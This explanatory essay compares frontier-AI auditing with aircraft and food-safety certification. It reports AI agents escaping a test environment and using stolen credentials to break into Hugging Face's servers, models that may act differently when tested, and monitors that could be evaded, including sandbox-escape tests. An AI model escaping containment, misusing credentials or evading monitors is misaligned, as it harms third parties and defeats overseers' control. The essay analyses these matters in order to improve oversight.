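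A safety framework, which is more specific to frontier AI, describes the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will add when a model reaches certain thresholds. An auditor can check whether Larkfield ran the tests and added the safeguards. But Larkfield wrote the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may well be improvements, but an auditor who checks only compliance has no basis for objecting if they are not.

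Larkfield could pass both checks and still be too dangerous. Suppose its framework requires stronger security for any model that scores above 60% on a written biology test, and its new model scores 55%. Larkfield has followed its framework, and it gets its ISO certificate because it has a responsible manager, complete records and an annual internal audit. Then the auditors ask experienced biologists to work with the model, and it helps them solve practical laboratory problems that the written test didn't cover. The auditors conclude that anyone who stole the model could do serious harm, and that Larkfield's security is too weak to prevent a theft.

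METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the danger becomes serious. An auditor who reported only one of them would give readers the wrong impression.

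Expertise alone also can't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Auditors may be able to estimate that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, but they have no special authority to decide that the strangers who would be harmed should accept those odds. A legislature or regulator could set the risk limit, and auditors could estimate whether a company is within it.

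### How much auditors take on trust

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade confidence in the audit, not the company's safety, so an audit at a high level could still produce a damning report. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors have to rely on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | What auditors take on trust | Access they need | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
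| AAL-1 | Much of what the company tells them | Some confidential information, mainly about a particular system | Yes, this was the best existing practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements | More confidential information, covering the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still less, though serious deception remains possible | Deeper access to the company's systems, staff and decisions | Not yet |
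| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | Enough to rule out such a deception | Not yet |

At AAL-1, Larkfield's auditors might run their own tests on the model it gives them, but they would largely rely on Larkfield's description of how it trained and protects that model. At AAL-2, they would look for independent evidence of both, and examine Larkfield's decisions and internal use of AI as well as the product on sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

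AAL-4 is demanding because a company controls most of the evidence about itself. To rule out serious deception, auditors would need to know that Larkfield had not trained a second model on undisclosed computers or deleted the logs of failed tests before the auditors arrived. Existing methods cannot establish this, and the paper calls for research and trial audits to make the two highest levels possible.

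The gap makes it harder for audits to slow a race. A customer choosing between two chatbots may be content with an AAL-1 audit, because most suppliers have little reason to stage an elaborate fraud. But if Larkfield's rival is going to hold back its own research because Larkfield has promised to do the same, it needs to know that Larkfield is not secretly cheating, and audits at the two lower levels cannot rule that out.

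### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic shows what a limited audit can establish. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's report is 186 pages long and covers four kinds of danger. One is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

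Anthropic supported that rating with several arguments. It considered its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also thought severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, based partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its tests of the current ones. If a model were misaligned anyway, safeguards such as monitoring might still prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic was less sure of this last argument, and called prevention only "somewhat likely" to succeed if hidden misalignment affected a model's behaviour everywhere.

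Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions. After its comments, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

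The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and after reading them the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

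An auditor can agree with a company's conclusion that a catastrophe is unlikely and still reject much of its argument. METR, for example, could judge a catastrophe unlikely because the models were too weak to cause one, without knowing whether they were misaligned. That reassurance lasts only as long as the models remain that weak. A company would have a better case for its next model if its safeguards had earned the reviewers' confidence.

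METR had reached a similar verdict in its review of the February report. It thought the survey Anthropic relied on was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about risk. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A certificate that showed only Anthropic's rating and METR's agreement would have left out both METR's criticisms and its reasons for agreeing.

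A failure that Anthropic disclosed also lends some support to the reviewers' doubts about monitoring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had not noticed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, and it revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding the gap. An auditor who read the safeguard's description and interviewed the people in charge of it could have missed the gap too. The auditor would have needed to test the safeguard in operation to find it.

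Anthropic has since given METR much more access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that under an arrangement announced on October 15, six METR staff members received company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information. METR's November reviews drew on extensive internal data, so the industry's best practice has probably moved beyond what Brundage and colleagues observed in January.

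### What employees may tell an evaluator

Access to files is of limited use to auditors if employees are afraid to explain them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about what an employee had told METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says that OpenAI cited his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without giving further details, and that talking to METR was his job.

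Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The researchers also write that they fear OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

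OpenAI rejects this account. It says an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the information was.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and few companies would open their files to auditors if employees could pass on anything they liked. But when nobody outside the company knows what the three did wrong, a cautious employee who meets an evaluator may decide to say as little as possible, and the evaluator would have no way to know what the employee had left out.

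Larkfield and its auditors could reduce this danger by agreeing in writing, before the audit starts, what employees may disclose and to whom. Employees could then answer questions within those limits without asking a manager first. Brundage and colleagues also want governments and developers to create safe harbors, which are legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would make the protection conditional on auditors following established good practice, so that it did not excuse carelessness with secrets.

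### Why a clean test proves little

Even honest auditors with full access have to rely on tests, which are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If Larkfield's model explains even once how to make a nerve agent, the auditors know that it can, but 1,000 refusals would be much weaker evidence that it can't.

In a simple case, a model fails with probability *r* on each independent attempt, and its chance of getting through *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* = 0.3% and *n* = 1,000, this is about 5%. So after 1,000 clean attempts, auditors can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that received 100,000 dangerous requests a year would help with about 300 of them. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, auditors would need about three million clean attempts.

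Real conditions are less favourable because attackers do not choose their requests at random. They keep trying until they find a wording that works and then share it. A model could refuse every request the auditors thought of and still have a weakness that anyone could exploit once it became public. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Searching records of past behaviour has the same weakness. After Anthropic found its fourth incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which a Claude model then reviewed more closely. Anthropic found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the original search provided, but the model could not catch incidents in transcripts the scan had missed.

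Some tests stop being informative once models become too good at them. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning the models' scores were close to the maximum. The company could once point to failed tasks as evidence that a model was not yet dangerous. When a model passes nearly every task, auditors need harder tests, which take time to build.

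Auditors may also be testing a different version of the model from the one people use. Developers usually run cybersecurity tests without the released model's safeguards, as Anthropic did in all four incidents. This is a sensible way to learn what the model can do, but it gives no direct evidence of how well the safeguards protect the public. A test with the safeguards on doesn't show what someone who stole the weights could do by running the model without them.

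Even the test environment may not match its description. In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Larkfield's auditors should therefore inspect the testing equipment, including any that belongs to other evaluators, as well as the scores.

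After release, the auditors rely on monitoring to tell whether a model still behaves as it did in the tests. One common method is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. This would become less useful if newer models could solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, or could control what it revealed. Larkfield could instead use a monitor that checks only the model's actions. To test it, the auditors might tell the model to escape from a weak simulated sandbox and see whether the monitor detected the attempt. Even if the monitor detected every attempt by this year's model, it might miss attempts by a more capable successor.

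The test would show whether a model can slip past the monitoring when instructed to, but not whether it would try to escape on its own. The result would still matter for an audit, because METR's confidence in October rested mainly on the limits of what Anthropic's models could do. An auditor who approved Larkfield's monitoring on this year's model would need to test it again on the next one, even if Larkfield had not changed it.

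### What an auditor could truthfully certify today

Larkfield's auditors could not honestly certify that its model is safe. They could sign a narrower statement, such as this one:

> Between September 1 and 30 we examined version 7 of Larkfield's model, with the safeguards that protect the public version. Larkfield ran the tests that its safety framework requires. We repeated a tenth of them and got similar results. We also tried 1,000 times to get help with biological weapons and never succeeded, but we could easily have missed a failure rate of one in 1,000. We interviewed 12 employees without their managers present. Larkfield did not show us its unreleased models, and we took its word that the test logs were complete. This statement expires when Larkfield changes the model or its safeguards, or on December 31, whichever comes first.

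A buyer could use this to compare Larkfield with a developer that skipped the tests or refused the interviews. An insurer would probably ask about the unreleased models before setting a price. A rival deciding whether to trust Larkfield's promises would be interested in the sentence about the logs.

The auditors could add their opinion of the remaining risk if they labelled it as a judgment and gave their reasons. Those reasons would affect how long anyone should rely on the opinion. If the auditors thought the risk was low because Larkfield's safeguards had withstood determined attacks, their opinion might still be of some use for the next model. If they thought it was low because version 7 was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, they would have to assess the risk again for version 8.

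## Aircraft certification and the use of the maker's own staff

Larkfield's auditors came from outside, so they had to learn about its model from the people who built it. Aviation regulators have the same difficulty, so they authorize some of the manufacturer's employees to do the checking. This arrangement, called delegated certification, has existed in the United States for more than 50 years, during which flying became very safe. But it contributed to the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months of each other.

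### How a new aircraft gets approved

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and which tests or calculations will show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then produces the evidence, and someone has to examine each item and find that the design complies. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

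A manufacturer can also have an old type certificate amended. The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, was the 12th derivative of a design from 1967. The FAA excused it from having a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts, partly because Boeing argued that adding one would cost too much.

The FAA lets manufacturers' own staff do much of the work of checking that an aircraft design meets its rules. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. It explains that the FAA has too few people to do everything itself and that a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Company staff were supposed to handle familiar, low-risk items so that the FAA could concentrate on new or critical ones. By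 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme it created in 2005, it instead authorizes companies, which appoint and manage their own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, the FAA office overseeing them had 45 employees. Only 24 were engineers, or about one for every 60 representatives, and they also had their own certification work to do.

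The FAA also gave Boeing more of the work as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The panel found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents about a new flight-control system for itself, but later delegated those too.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS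 could repeatedly push the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally.

The House committee found several gaps between what Boeing's staff knew and what they told the FAA.

| Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|
| In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that anyone reported the test |
| In 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system | MCAS did not get the scrutiny due to a new system |
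| In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds | Hours later, officials unaware of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| In 2016, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | The representative did not pass the concerns on |

Boeing denies hiding MCAS, and wrote to the committee that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. The Joint Authorities panel agreed that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of the system, but found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments. The panel believed that if the agency's engineers had known the details, they would probably have asked for a special study and discovered that the stabilizer could overpower another flight control.

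At least four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the 2012 simulator test. The result cast doubt on a basic safety assumption in FAA guidance, that pilots will react to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing replied that it had no obligation to share the documents containing the result. The committee accepted that not every omission it found broke the rules, so a representative could follow them and still not tell the FAA about a serious danger.

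In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain later reported some of the warnings but not that the crew had used the cutout switches. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

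### Commercial pressure on Boeing's representatives

Boeing was in a race with Airbus, whose A320neo threatened the 737's sales. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each 737 MAX if the FAA required simulator training. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 on firm order and options on another 191, so a requirement could have cost Boeing from $200 million to almost $400 million on this contract alone.

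According to notes of the 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Representatives were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. An engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one, representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought the new system lacked this check.

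Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, and more than 520 replied. Of these, 39% had perceived undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When members of Congress asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure. Many of them may still have been afraid to. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond.

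Replacing the representatives with government inspectors would not have removed the pressure entirely. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the safety staff replied, so the most dissatisfied may be overrepresented.

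### The 2020 reform and Boeing's recovered powers

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a company chooses as representatives and give them advisers at the agency. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain critical findings. The act makes it unlawful for a company's supervisors to interfere with the representatives' work.

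These rules address what went wrong on the MAX, but the representatives are still on the company's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reorganized its certification unit to better protect the unit's members, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA also limited production after a panel flew off a MAX in midair in January 2024. The FAA has since raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

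In September 2025, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with government inspectors (FAA, 2025). The FAA restored this power for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026, because Boeing's inspections and its own had produced comparable findings over eight months (FAA, 2026). The agency had renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years in May 2025.

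The alternating weeks were a sensible test, because if Boeing's inspectors had been much more lenient, they would probably have found fewer faults than the FAA's. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results, so its inspectors may have been stricter than usual. The FAA could learn more by rechecking a random sample of aircraft after Boeing has approved them.

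These certificates would not have stopped MCAS, because the fault was in the approved design and even a perfectly built MAX had it. The review of the smaller MAX-7 is better evidence of how the FAA now examines designs. The FAA (2026) approved the aircraft in August after "almost a decade" of review, during which the agency carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and the way pilots interact with the aircraft. The FAA has given routine inspections back to Boeing while staying closely involved in the riskiest design work, which is how delegation was originally supposed to work.

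### Audits and route restrictions for airlines

A sound aircraft can still crash if the airline maintains it badly or trains its pilots poorly. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, therefore has an operational safety audit, including checks on flying, maintenance and cargo handling. Since 2009, airlines have had to pass it to be members. Airlines also use the results to decide whose flights to sell under their own names, so an airline that fails can lose business even if no government acts.

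IATA reports that audited airlines had 0.92 accidents per million flights in 2024, compared with 1.70 for the others. This does not mean that the audit prevented almost half of their accidents. Suppose careful airlines have 0.8 accidents per million flights and careless ones 2.0, and that the audit changes nobody's behaviour. If careful airlines operate 90% of the audited flights and 25% of the unaudited ones, the rates are

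audited: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.92

unaudited: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.70.

An audit with no effect on safety could therefore produce the gap that IATA reports. It would still help passengers choose an airline by identifying the careful ones. To find out whether it also makes airlines safer, researchers could measure how each airline's safety changes after its first audit and compare that with the change at similar unaudited airlines. Airlines that joined only because IATA made the audit compulsory would be especially informative. Differences in aircraft, airports and weather would complicate the comparison, as would the small number of accidents each year.

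Governments can impose a stronger penalty by restricting access to their airports. The FAA checks whether other countries' regulators supervise airlines to international standards. If a regulator falls short, its country's airlines can't add routes to the United States, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights. The FAA rated Mexico below these standards from May 2021 to September 2023. Even careful Mexican airlines faced the restrictions, which was unfair to them but gave them a reason to press their government for better supervision.

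The European Union bans individual airlines as well as whole countries' fleets. The House committee notes that Lion Air was on the EU blacklist from 2007 to 2016. Such a ban protects passengers from a badly run airline, but not from a badly designed aircraft. Ethiopian Airlines had a good reputation for pilot training, yet one of its MAX jets crashed, as one of Lion Air's had. Airlines around the world had bought the MAX, which the American regulator had certified as safe.

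### Checks on the certifier

Certifiers make mistakes, and someone has to find them. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report dangerous incidents in confidence to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Regulators and manufacturers can then learn about a fault before it kills anyone, but only if the reports contain the right details. The Lion Air captain's log entry omitted the information the next crew most needed.

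Reports are also of little use if the people who receive them do not act. In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Grounding the fleet would have meant admitting that the agency had made a serious error in approving the aircraft. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

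The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American aviation accidents, is independent of the FAA and does not certify aircraft, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston in January 2013, it blamed the companies involved and also the FAA, which had failed to spot the design fault during certification. The board cannot compel the FAA to change its rules, but it publishes its findings, which makes a bad approval hard to ignore.

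Frontier AI has no equivalent body. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. A developer that didn't want to know what had happened, or didn't want the public to know, could decline to invite anyone. An independent investigator would need the legal power to obtain records and interview staff without the developer's consent, and would need to be separate from whoever had certified the model.

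### What AI regulators could borrow

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American auditing regimes. They found that governments tend to be more involved when outsiders could suffer great harm, when risks are uncertain, and when evidence is sensitive or expensive to check. In aviation and some other regimes, public bodies were heavily involved in designing audits and in collecting and judging evidence. They therefore recommend that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. Supervised private auditors could handle much of the rest, such as reviews of management and security.

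The 737 MAX shows that a government can be responsible for a decision it knows little about. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, though they call this a rough approximation, and their study describes existing regimes without measuring how well they work. Still, an AI regulator with two dozen engineers would probably end up delegating as the FAA did.

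Delegating to developers' own employees would have advantages, because they understand the models and already have access to them, but Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". The METR staff who work inside Anthropic are a promising alternative, because Anthropic does not employ them. If a regulator relied on Larkfield's employees, it could insist on approving each one and speaking to them without a manager present.

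A duty to disclose bad results would be at least as important. Under the rules that applied to the MAX, nobody had to tell the FAA about the test pilot's 10-second response. An AI regulator could require Larkfield to report any test that contradicts an assumption in its safety case, even if no one asks. Larkfield should also have to repeat its risk assessment whenever it gives a model new powers, a step Boeing skipped after making MCAS stronger.

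### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Aviation engineers can often calculate how likely a system is to fail. FAA guidance sets a target of around one failure in a billion flight hours for the most dangerous failures. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, a system that relies on it alone falls far short of that target. If two such sensors fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. AI developers have few reliable failure rates for such calculations. Their safeguards may also not be independent, since a trick that works on Larkfield's model could also work on a monitor built from the same model.

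Aviation accidents are also easy to count. US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year between 2010 and 2018 and had one passenger death in that period. Against that record, two crashes of a new aircraft model within five months stood out immediately. By contrast, an AI system's contribution to a cyberattack or a bad medical decision may never be discovered.

Finally, aircraft designs change slowly. Airlines fly the same model for decades, so a review that takes years can be worthwhile. If Larkfield's model had to wait as long as the MAX-7, it would be obsolete long before anyone could use it. The mix of occasional deep reviews and quicker checks that Brundage and colleagues propose would suit AI better, but it would give a certifier less time to find the kind of design fault that the FAA missed in a review that took years.

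AI regulators might have an advantage over aviation regulators once they found a fault. If a model ran only on Larkfield's own servers, Larkfield could withdraw it within hours, whereas airlines had to park hundreds of aircraft. But if Larkfield had published the model's weights, nobody could recall all the copies.

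## Food safety audits demanded by buyers

Farms and food factories seldom need the kind of approval a new aircraft needs, and the US government has too few inspectors to watch them all closely. Supermarkets and food manufacturers have filled much of this gap by requiring their suppliers to hire private auditors. US law does not require these audits, but a supplier that refuses one will struggle to sell to a large retailer.

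### How retailers came to require audits

Outside audits of food plants were rare before 1993, according to Food Processing's *Are Food Processors in Audit Overload?* (2014). That year, investigators traced an *E. coli* outbreak to hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box. The outbreak killed four children. Outbreaks are expensive for everyone who handled the food. One law firm has recovered more than $500 million for victims, according to Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third Party Food Safety Audits* (2014). An audit gives a retailer some evidence about a farm its staff may never visit, and may help the retailer defend itself in court. It costs the retailer little because the supplier usually pays.

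Retailers and trade groups wrote different standards, so a supplier with several customers could face several audits a year. In May 2000 the industry launched the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) to reduce this duplication. GFSI compares existing standards with a common list of requirements and recognizes those that meet it, but it does not inspect farms or factories. The owner of a recognized standard, such as the British Retail Consortium, sets the rules. A certifier sends auditors to the supplier and issues the certificate, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent.

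A retailer that accepts the certificate is relying on all of these organizations, most of which it has never dealt with. GFSI cautions that the standards it recognizes are not equal. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) noted that nobody had yet evaluated whether GFSI's approach worked.

### A day with a checklist

Auditors typically visit once a year, on a date the supplier knows. They walk through the plant, read its procedures and work down a checklist, which at one large auditing firm had more than 300 items. They deduct points for faults and give the supplier a score. Some audits cost as little as $1,000. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, spent about $8,000 per inspection in 2009.

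Primus Labs, one of the largest auditors of fresh produce, failed suppliers that had a single "egregious" fault or scored below 80%. The pass rate in 2010 was 98.7%, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012).

Suppose that 10% of suppliers were dangerous in 2010 and that only dangerous ones failed. Of every 1,000 suppliers, 100 were dangerous and 13 failed, so 87 of the 987 that passed, or about 8.8%, were dangerous. Even with no mistaken failures, a pass would have lowered a buyer's estimate of the chance that a supplier was dangerous only from 10% to 8.8%. A high pass rate can be innocent, since suppliers know the checklist and can fix faults before the visit.

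### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) made peanut butter and paste that other companies put into crackers and ice cream. In March 2008 Eugene Hatfield, an auditor from the American Institute of Baking (AIB), rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior," with 910 points out of 1,000. That autumn people across the country began to fall ill with salmonella. CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009) reports 714 confirmed cases in 46 states and says infection may have contributed to nine deaths. Most people with food poisoning never get a lab test, so officials estimated a much higher total, about 22,500 illnesses.

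*The New York Times* reconstructed the audit in an article that CorpWatch reprinted as *US: Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*. PCA paid for the audit and knew when Hatfield was coming. He had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. People familiar with the audit said that he had asked for more time, but that PCA had agreed to pay for it only in future years.

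Hatfield's assignment did not include testing for salmonella. He confirmed that the plant had a system for testing its products, but the audit indicates that he did not ask for the salmonella results. He therefore did not learn that PCA had found the bacteria in its products as early as June 2007. After the outbreak, he wrote in an email that he had never thought salmonella would survive in peanut butter.

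AIB's president, James Munyon, defended the audit in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). He said that Hatfield had extensive experience in the peanut industry, although the *Times* had described him as an expert in fresh produce. Munyon also pointed out that a second auditor, NSF Cook & Thurber, gave the plant 91 out of 100 the following month. The insurer AIG, not PCA, paid for that audit, and according to PCA's lawyers it then sold PCA recall insurance. State inspectors, whom PCA did not pay either, found only minor problems. AIB's dependence on PCA for its fee therefore can't be the whole explanation.

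Advance notice of audits probably contributed. A former manager told a newspaper that staff cleaned the plant thoroughly only before the annual audit, and that it was a mess again within weeks. According to Munyon's account, PCA also had seven positive salmonella tests in early 2008, then retested, got negative results and shipped the product. Salmonella is often unevenly spread through food, so a product can be contaminated even if a second sample tests negative.

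PCA also lied to its customers directly. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*, managers forged laboratory certificates for food that had tested positive or had never been tested. A judge sentenced the company's president, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

The high score may have discouraged plant workers, the people best placed to raise an alarm. When the *Times* asked them why they had not pursued their own concerns, they cited the audit's findings.

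### Jensen Farms

Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, had packed cantaloupes for 20 years without a reported safety problem. One of its large customers sent a list of about ten acceptable auditors to Frontera Produce, the farm's distributor. The farm chose Primus Labs from the list, and Primus subcontracted the audits to Bio Food Safety.

In August 2010 Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, gave the packing facility an audit score of 95%. At the time, the farm was adding chlorine to the water that cooled the melons. The owners told the House committee's staff that Walzel had called the cooler's recirculating water a possible hazard and advised them to consider other equipment. Walzel said he did not remember whether he had given any advice. The farm replaced the cooler with second-hand machinery that had processed potatoes and was hard to clean, and it stopped using chlorine.

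On July 25, 2011, another Bio Food Safety auditor spent about four hours at the facility and gave it 96%, again a "superior" rating. He recorded three major deficiencies, including a lack of hot water for washing hands. He also wrote on the front page that the wash water contained no antimicrobial solution, which the FDA later considered a probable cause of the contamination. This cost the farm no points because Primus's policy was to deduct points only for breaking regulations. Walzel told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions…. regulations are law," and the FDA had published only guidance on handling melons.

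PCA had kept its test results from its customers, but anyone who read the front page of the Jensen audit could have learned about the water. Frontera's executives could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something. One Frontera executive had visited the farm shortly before the audit and focused mainly on its documents, particularly the format of its shipment records.

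When FDA inspectors arrived unannounced on September 10, they took 39 samples from around the facility and found listeria in 13. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012) gives a final count of 147 illnesses and 33 deaths.

The auditor had not taken any samples. Nobody knows how contaminated the facility was in July, but if listeria had been on a third of its surfaces, ten random swabs would have had a 98% chance of finding it (1 − (2/3)^10). If it had been on only one surface in 20, the chance would have been about 40%. Primus later argued in court that nobody had hired it to test for microbes, according to barfblog's *Hairnets and pole barns*, and that people would have bought and eaten the melons whatever the score. Its opponents replied that the farm could not have sold them without high marks. Primus had an obvious interest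 in arguing that its score made no difference, but that is a striking defense for an auditor.

### Do private audits predict or improve safety?

Other companies have caused outbreaks after doing well in audits. AIB had rated an Iowa egg producer "superior" before a 2010 salmonella outbreak that made about 2,000 people ill. The factory that made the snack Veggie Booty had an "excellent" rating in 2007, but the audit did not cover the supplier of its contaminated spices.

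These cases are weaker evidence against audits than they seem. If nearly every large supplier has passed an audit, almost any supplier that causes a large outbreak will have passed one, even if audits have prevented many other outbreaks. A better test would compare outbreak rates among suppliers with high and low audit scores. Powell and colleagues knew of no study that had made this comparison.

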